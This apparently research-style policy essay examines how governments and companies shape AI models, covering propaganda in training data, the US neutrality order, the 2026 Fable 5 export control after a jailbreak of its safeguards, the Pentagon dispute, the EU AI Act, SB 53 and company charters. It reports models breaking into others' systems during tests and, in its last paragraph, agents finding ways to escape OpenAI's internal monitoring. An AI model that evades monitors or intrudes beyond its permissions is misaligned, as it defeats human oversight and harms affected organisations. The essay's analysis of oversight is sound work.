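This is the best causal evidence in these studies, because the researchers controlled the model's training text. It does not show how large the effect is in commercial models, whose developers use far more text, do much more training afterwards and keep the details private. To test commercial models, Waight and colleagues compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine people who didn't know which was which judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. On questions not about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time, as they would by chance.

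The researchers found a similar pattern across 37 countries that are each home to most of the world's speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the tests on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Of nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the answers most favourable to China in both languages. The international comparison can't separate the effect of what governments publish from the effect of what citizens write out of fear or conviction.

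Governments can influence models this way without planning to. Officials in Beijing were presumably writing for Chinese readers, and American developers collected their writing along with everything else. Now that governments know this can happen, they have a reason to publish text in order to influence models.

### The American order on neutrality

The United States has used federal procurement to try to influence models' answers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first requires models to be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis. The second requires them to be neutral and nonpartisan, and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into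 a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

The White House budget office issued the implementing rules in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The rules rely mainly on disclosure. Suppliers provide documents about the model and its acceptable uses and give users a way to report bad answers, but they don't have to hand over the model's weights. Under the order, a supplier that breaks the terms may have to pay for removing its model.

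The order is much weaker than China's system, because a company that dislikes its terms can still sell to buyers outside the federal government without permission. But most developers would rather maintain one model than two, so a condition meant for federal offices could affect the public version too. The order also names one ideology as its example of bias, which suggests to suppliers which answers officials are likely to check.

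Neutrality is hard to define. The Oversight Board's researchers asked models to answer yes or no on whether Turkey's president had done a good job. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to choose, and Grok 4 Fast said no. A supplier could defend either response as neutral, the first because it takes no side and the second because the model applies the same blunt standard to most leaders. The ban on intentional bias also wouldn't cover a model that had picked up Beijing's views from its training data, because nobody intended the result, so only the rule on truthfulness would apply.

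Nobody seems to have published a test that shows whether the order changed any model. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, says Anthropic has reported that Claude scored 94 per cent on the company's own measure of political even-handedness. A single score can't show how the model would have answered without the order, and companies already had commercial reasons to avoid looking partisan. A better study would put the same questions to versions released before and after July 2025, and compare models from companies that sell to the government with models from companies that don't.

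### What a refusal rate leaves out

The post-training that teaches a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions can also teach it to refuse questions about an imprisoned writer. The method works equally well whether a safety team or a ministry chooses the forbidden subjects. Better alignment techniques therefore also give governments a more reliable way to enforce their official positions.

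A model's overall refusal rate doesn't show which topics it refuses to discuss. If a test has 50 questions about making weapons and 50 about political prisoners, a model that refuses only the weapons questions and a model that refuses only the political ones both have a refusal rate of 50 per cent. China's registration test has a similar problem. Its questions cover both discrimination and loyalty to official values, so a high score doesn't show which of them the developer worked on.

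The Oversight Board avoided this by reporting each kind of request separately. Its researchers also asked models to justify violence against leaders or institutions, or to write a limerick depicting or endorsing it. Models refused 94 per cent of these requests for permissive countries and 92 per cent for restrictive ones, so a general difference in caution did not cause the large gap in political criticism. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, which never refused to criticise a government, still refused 73 and 72 per cent of the violent requests. But when asked to justify violence, Gemini 3 Flash did so 46 per cent of the time, a safety concern that would not show up in its results on political criticism alone.

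A low refusal rate can hide censorship too. Kimi's answer about Australia and the answer that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist don't count as refusals. Testers have to read the responses and decide which requests a model should refuse. They would probably agree about a recipe for nerve gas, but they might disagree about a limerick in which somebody throws a custard pie at a king, which the Oversight Board's definition of violence would include.

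## Cases from 2026: the US government and frontier models

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its model Fable 5, and Anthropic changed what the model refuses to do before the government let it return. This is a rare case in which outsiders know why a model refuses a request. Anthropic was already suing the Defense Department, which had blacklisted the company for insisting on limits to military use of its models.

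### The export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable, the public version, had safeguards to stop it from helping hackers. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that helps organisations fix flaws in important software before attackers find them.

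Officials were already uneasy about who could use the technology. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*, drawing partly on The Washington Post, that the government had approved 111 organisations to get an earlier version of Mythos, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

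Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States.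 Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick eased the controls only for Mythos on 26 June, exempting certain trusted partners and the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, for US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable's users regained access the next day.

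In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and an older model answers the blocked requests. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic accepted this safety tax under government pressure, but its rivals did not have to. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models, prompt warnings about serious ways to bypass their safeguards, and compute for government testing.

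### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the administration then acted "reluctantly". Sacks found the refusal inconsistent with Anthropic's image as a safety-first company, since it had wanted Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon. He considered any way of accessing such a weapon serious. He denied that the order was related to the company's earlier disputes with the government.

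Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release, and that none found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic considered the reported flaw narrow and its results minor, and doubted that any developer can make a model immune to every such method. It argued that if one narrow flaw justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything.

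The two sides were partly talking about different things. Officials worried about the abilities that the safeguards were meant to block, while Anthropic was describing what had got past them. Some evidence supports each concern. The AI Security Institute had tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it once in ten attempts, and an early version of Mythos succeeded more often. But when Anthropic tested eight less capable models on the one attack demonstration that Fable had produced for Amazon's researchers, all eight could produce it too.

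Anthropic ran the second comparison itself and had a lot to lose, so outside opinion matters. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, reporter Amrith Ramkumar said that many security experts who had seen the report thought the government had overreacted. The government released little of its own evidence, but from what is public, the flaw looks minor.

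The order may still have been reasonable when Lutnick issued it. Officials were reacting to a day-old report, and Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a much broader way past such safeguards. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for caution applies to irreversible harm, such as the theft of a hospital's records, which nobody could undo even if Anthropic switched Fable off within hours. A short pause to check the report would be easy to defend on those grounds, but a ban of more than two weeks is harder to defend if other models could produce the same results all along.

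### Who decides, and who loses access

A better estimate of the danger would still have left open who should judge it. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. In July he told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that evaluating models was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Kessler's and Anthropic's statements may both be true, since strong safeguards can still have a weakness, but outsiders cannot check without seeing the evaluation.

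Lutnick also used an unusual procedure, an "is-informed" letter, which is a private notice to a single company that it needs a licence. Kessler said such letters don't require the review by other departments that ordinary licence applications get. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), one of the two legal grounds concerned the risk of a technology reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick's letter nevertheless covered foreign nationals from all countries, including allies.

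It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user receives answers but not the model's weights. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory might use those answers for distillation. The essay disputes this reasoning because, under the same rules, giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program does not count as releasing its source code, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

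Five days earlier, four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked Lutnick whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, what Anthropic had to do to restore access, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A developer trying to obey the law would need to know all of this in advance.

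The delay hurt people who had no part in the dispute. According to Anthropic, Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people. American security teams lost access along with everyone else, while attackers could still use other models. Companies abroad learned that a foreign government could remove overnight a product they relied on. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, Andrew Bloster of the software security firm Black Duck said that security leaders around the world were now wary of depending on such services.

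The order also restrained only one developer and left its competitors free to sell. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level of danger, and that any that did would also have to go through the government. If officials apply that standard consistently, it may become a common rule for all developers. But a company can't tell where the limit is from a private letter to a rival. Anthropic, which accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, asked for a transparent process written into law and for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

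### The dispute over military use

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, acted through procurement. The best account of the facts is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, because both sides could contest its contents. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use for the department always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those terms in place, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

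That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without limits. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

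Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the department's case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said they were "very close".

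Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in one such operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and that the two limits existed only as written terms. On 27 August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, but added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

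The federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a broader 2018 law, by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. The majority reasoned that the department would need new versions of Claude, that Anthropic influences each version's behaviour through training, and that this influence could count as "manipulation" under the 2018 law even if the company meant well. The earlier law covers sabotage by an adversary, so the majority saw no conflict with the California ruling.

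The two courts thus considered different stages of a model's development and use. Anthropic can't sabotage a model that the department has already installed, but it decides what the next one will refuse to do. Every developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests has the same power. On the majority's reading, ordinary alignment work might therefore make a supplier a security risk if it prevented something the department wanted. Judge Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or face the same label.

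Defenders of the department appeal to democratic authority. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its product. Hegseth likewise said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. The argument has some force, because voters can't remove Anthropic's executives. But it is a much stronger argument for buying from another company, which nobody disputed, than for barring contractors from using Anthropic's products in unrelated work.

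Unlike the supplier of the police cameras, Anthropic refused its customer's terms. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's refusal, which therefore changed who supplied the Pentagon but may not have changed what the Pentagon can do.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court probably would, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Until a court rules otherwise, the designation under the 2018 law stands, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work. But the California court cited April news reports that two other agencies, the National Security Agency and NASA, had begun using an early version of Mythos.

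### The executive order and the accord

Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, a week before Fable's release. It directs agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before its public release. Officials and the developer can then choose trusted partners for early use. The order also creates a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to share information about software flaws.

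The export control put pressure on developers to follow the order's voluntary procedure. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the procedure, S&P Global reported. Another developer had already shown its new models to officials and, at their request, announced on 26 June that it would release them first to a small group of partners. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime". Such a regime may well catch dangerous models early, but it also lets officials treat a company they dislike more harshly than one they trust, because there is no published standard against which to compare their decisions.

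The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, relies on companies to check themselves. The signatories, as listed by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The two-page text sets out four layers of control:

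1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into computer systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

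The concern about unintended break-ins arose because Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The accord creates no legal duties and sets no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, though the text states that it may make sense to turn the measures into law later. The outside auditor is the accord's most useful part, because somebody without a stake in the release date may find what the developer missed. But the auditor reports to the board of the company it audits, and the board can still decide to go ahead. In Gan's model, audits could likewise reduce the risk but would not slow the race.

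### Opposition to government control

Some critics of the June order think government should not control access to AI at all. Danny Jenkins, head of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that restrictions would leave the United States behind, because criminals ignore export rules. He would rather the government strengthened its defences. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, compares the order to the American attempt in the 1990s to restrict strong encryption as a munition, which failed because anyone could copy the mathematics. The essay accepts that export controls on chipmaking equipment have slowed China, but argues that a trained model is only a file that can cross a border in seconds.

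The comparison fits models whose weights anyone can download, but it fits Fable badly because Anthropic kept the weights and users lost access the same evening. The essay makes a better point that controlling one hosted model achieves little if a rival sells a similar one. The order's value therefore depended on how much better Mythos was than rival models.

In 2025 the administration dropped a Biden-era rule that would have controlled exports of model weights, saying that the rule stifled innovation. But a year later it imposed a control on mere access to models. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Even so, a company that wants less government involvement might prefer a narrow published rule to a letter that can arrive without warning.

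Others in the industry supported some controls. Mike Britton of Abnormal AI told ITPro that releasing Mythos to vetted organisations was the right approach for a model this capable.

### What a few cases can establish

The Fable case shows that a government can remove a frontier model from worldwide use in one day under existing law, or at least under a reading of that law that no company wanted to test by disobeying. There is also evidence that the model itself changed, which is missing for the American neutrality order. Both the removal and the change depended on Anthropic being in the United States and running the model on computers it controlled. A government with no frontier developer in its territory could not have done the same, nor could the US government if Anthropic had published the weights.

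It is much harder to tell whether the order made anyone safer. Nobody knows whether an attacker would have used the reported flaw between 12 and 30 June, or how many flaws defenders failed to repair because they had lost their best tool. To find out, researchers would need records of attacks and repairs from before, during and after the shutdown, and from a comparable period without one.

The export control and the military dispute involved the same company and the same administration within the same few months, so they are not independent evidence about how governments behave. Sacks may be right that the two were unrelated, but testing this would require a case where a company on good terms with the White House released a model with a similar flaw.

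Much of what is known about the events of June comes from unnamed people with a stake in how those events are portrayed. The military dispute is better documented because it went to court, where the government had to hand over internal memos and emails. Disputes that companies and officials settle quietly leave no such record, so the cases outsiders can study in detail are probably not typical.

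## What laws, company charters and public funds require

The US government acted against Anthropic through a private letter and a contract dispute, but many of AI developers' ongoing duties are set out in public documents. The table covers the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, the arrangements that control OpenAI and Anthropic, and two public programmes, Britain's Sovereign AI fund and Spain's ALIA language models. It groups what they require or provide by whether it makes a system safer or determines which systems may exist or who benefits. The last column gives the status in early December 2026.

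| Text | Making a system safer | Which systems may exist | Who gains | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: banned uses | Safeguards against abusive sexual images | Ten banned practices | Nothing direct | Eight bans since February 2025, two since 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses | Risk management, data checks, logs, human oversight | No sale without an assessment | Lighter paperwork for smaller firms | Not until December 2027 or August 2028 |
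| AI Act: general-purpose models | Tests, security and incident reports for the most powerful | Commission can demand a model's withdrawal | Developers need a copyright policy | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Nothing | Plan for a public computing centre | Since January 2026 |
| OpenAI's agreements with two states | Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Foundation can replace directors | Foundation owns part of the company | Since October 2025 |
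| Anthropic's charter and trust | Directors must weigh the public benefit | Trust elects most directors | About 5% of shares in a benefit fund | New share classes for the 2026 stock market listing |
| Sovereign AI fund | Nothing specific | Chooses start-ups to support | State owns shares in some of them | Investing since April 2026 |
| ALIA | Outsiders can inspect the models | Pays for models in Spain's languages | Free to reuse | Models published |

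### The EU AI Act and its timetable

The AI Act's first eight bans cover practices such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, inferring employees' emotions and building face databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet. The Act exempts military and national security uses.

The Act would only partly have protected the protesters in the hypothetical camera case. It bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, but police can also compare recorded footage with photographs afterwards. The Act classes this as high-risk and forbids untargeted searches with no link to a criminal offence. Joining a lawful march is not an offence, so the search would be illegal, but this rule applies only from December 2027. Until then, the protesters would have to rely on data protection law.

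High-risk uses also include recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. In most cases they assess their own compliance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed these requirements from August 2026 to December 2027 for these uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason was that the technical standards developers need were late. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated these changes from a larger package to pass them before the old deadline. The changes took effect on 27 July, six days before that deadline.

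The same amendment could help with the skin-cancer model that missed tumours in patients with dark skin. It lets organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as those that build them, process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A health service can therefore compare error rates between groups two years before the Act requires the model's developer to do so.

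Under the European Commission's draft guidance, as Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* summarises it, developers of general-purpose systems can avoid the high-risk rules by consistently excluding high-risk uses from their technical documents, marketing and contracts. An employer who uses a chatbot to rank job applicants anyway may then take on the developer's duties. This settles who is responsible but doesn't make the chatbot better at ranking applicants.

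Separate rules cover general-purpose models. All developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If a model took more than 10^25 calculations to train, the Act presumes that it poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then run tests that include attacks on the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission's power to fine these developers took effect a year later, according to the dates in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not appear to have used this power yet.

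### From article to test to report

One of the new bans shows how a legal duty becomes an engineering task. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale of AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers ordinary image tools if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the developer lacks adequate safeguards. A recital, which guides the interpretation of the law but is not binding by itself, lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse.

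Suppose a company sells a photo editor. Its engineers first turn the legal definition of an intimate image into instructions for testers. A realistic picture that exposes more of a real person's body without consent counts, but a cartoon does not. The engineers then write 1,000 forbidden requests, some of them disguised or translated, and run each one 20 times. Without safeguards, 1,000 of the 20,000 attempts succeed. After the engineers retrain the model and add a filter that checks every finished picture, ten succeed. They also test 1,000 legitimate requests, such as medical images, and the editor now refuses 30 of them, which is part of the safety tax.

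The law doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. According to the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. If 2,000 people a day try to misuse this editor, it will produce one illegal picture a day. If competitors achieve a tenth of that rate with methods anyone can use, the company will find its rate hard to defend. The required level of safety can therefore rise without any change in the law.

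The company should keep its test results because the authorities can ask for them, but the ban does not require it to send them to anyone before launch. The first outside check may therefore be a victim's complaint. The company must also fix weaknesses that users find. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and national authorities supervise most others. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a case, the office has four months to say whether it will. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

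### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

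California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On reporting, the law goes further than the White House accord, which names no public authority to receive reports (Görgen, 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*).

SB 53 does not let the state stop a release or set a minimum level of safety. Its strongest provision requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Since companies write their own frameworks, they have a reason to promise little or write vaguely. They can also weaken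 a framework at any time if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to a filing cited in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute (Lévesque, 2026). At that rate the company takes in $1 million about every 12 minutes. A developer may worry more about bad publicity than about a fine of that size. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of revenue, which would be about $1 billion on the same figures.

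The threshold of 10^26 calculations is a further weakness because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. The law does not cover a dangerous model that stays under the threshold.

### Who controls the companies

Company charters can assign authority over safety decisions where the law does not. ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (2024) observed that the leading AI companies had adopted unusual structures to protect their social purpose from the pressure to maximise profit. OpenAI and Anthropic are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. In Delaware, where both are registered, members of the public can't sue over that balance, but shareholders can if they own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in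 a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less.

| Company | Legal form | Who chooses the directors | Who can sue over the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation | The foundation | Shareholders above the threshold; two state attorneys general can enforce their agreements |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with a trust | The trust elects most; a share held by the founders decides the rest | Shareholders above the threshold |
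| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary company | Alphabet's shareholders, with about half the votes held by its two founders | Nobody, because the mission is not a legal duty |

OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control of the company when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. But nearly all the staff wanted him back and threatened to leave, and the board could not run the company without them. Altman returned within five days. Fan and Nguyen trace the conflict to the combination of a nonprofit and a for-profit business in one organisation.

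The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions when they let OpenAI restructure in 2025. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned on the restructuring, counts 20 concessions in its *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026). It thinks the most important is the requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission when making safety and security decisions. This duty is stricter than the ordinary balancing test, and public officials can enforce it. But outsiders rarely see such decisions, and at the time of the restructuring the foundation and the company had almost the same directors, so the foundation's directors would mostly have been supervising themselves.

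Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is run by trustees who have no financial stake in the company. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the trust has one special share that elects a majority of the board. The seven founders control another special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. If most of the founders can't agree, that share follows the public shareholders' vote. Public shareholders will therefore seldom determine the outcome of a vote.

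The trust's majority on Anthropic's board has been weaker in practice than on paper. Before the share sale, the trust could fill four of the seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). One of the four had been empty since May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs the trust was still unpublished in early October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing for the share sale as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust protects the mission against outside investors much better than against the people who run the company.

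Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and governance risks* describes a paper on the trade-off in letting investors override directors who are meant to protect a company's mission. Those directors can then do investors less harm, but they also have less power to insist on safety. A company can also give up its status as a benefit corporation. Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that Elon Musk's xAI did so but still claimed the status in court as late as May 2025.

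Lévesque compares the three companies in the table and concludes that all of them ultimately resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest. A good deal of evidence supports this. DeepMind's founders negotiated for years to get a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. In February 2025, Google also dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Digital Watch's *OpenAI backs away from for-profit transition amid scrutiny* explains that when OpenAI restructured, it replaced a cap on investors' returns of 100 times their original stake with ordinary shares, whose value has no limit. Returns above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit, much as they would under a Windfall Clause.

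Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is an exception. The company lost government business and risked far more, although the disputed contract was worth less than 1 per cent of its 2026 revenue. But the refusal is little evidence that the trust works, because Amodei led it himself. Three companies are also too few to separate the effect of legal structure from those of leadership and competition.

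The charters affect who benefits as well as who decides. Lichtenberg reports that each Anthropic founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, and that the company has put about 5 per cent of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund. The founders will still choose which causes to support, so the money may do a lot of good without the public having any say in how it is spent.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

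In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to pause the training of more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The company removed that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic promises to disclose more and to try to match or exceed competitors on safety. It promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

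Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models. Anthropic takes the same position in the filing for the share sale, according to Mowshowitz. It would slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to improve AI.

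Gan's model only partly supports Anthropic's argument. In the model, restraint by one laboratory reduced the risk much less than a common rule did, but it still helped because rivals slowed down too. For the argument to hold, Anthropic has to be substantially more careful than its rivals, or they have to respond to its pause by speeding up. The company is poorly placed to judge impartially whether it is more careful.

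On 18 November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited its abandoned commitment to pause. The Next Web named Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signatories, and the Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories disagree widely about AI, which makes it harder to dismiss them as one faction. But the statement does not show that other developers are safer. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

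The old commitment was never easy to enforce, because Anthropic wrote it and judged whether it had kept it, and its board could change it after consulting the trust. If the commitment had been part of a framework under SB 53, California could have penalised Anthropic for breaking it but not for removing it.

### Outside evaluators

Anthropic accepted more outside scrutiny. In October 2026 it announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

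In an earlier example of this kind of access, two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. METR reported in October that they had found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. They also learned that the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders who could only send questions to the finished model would probably never have discovered the gap.

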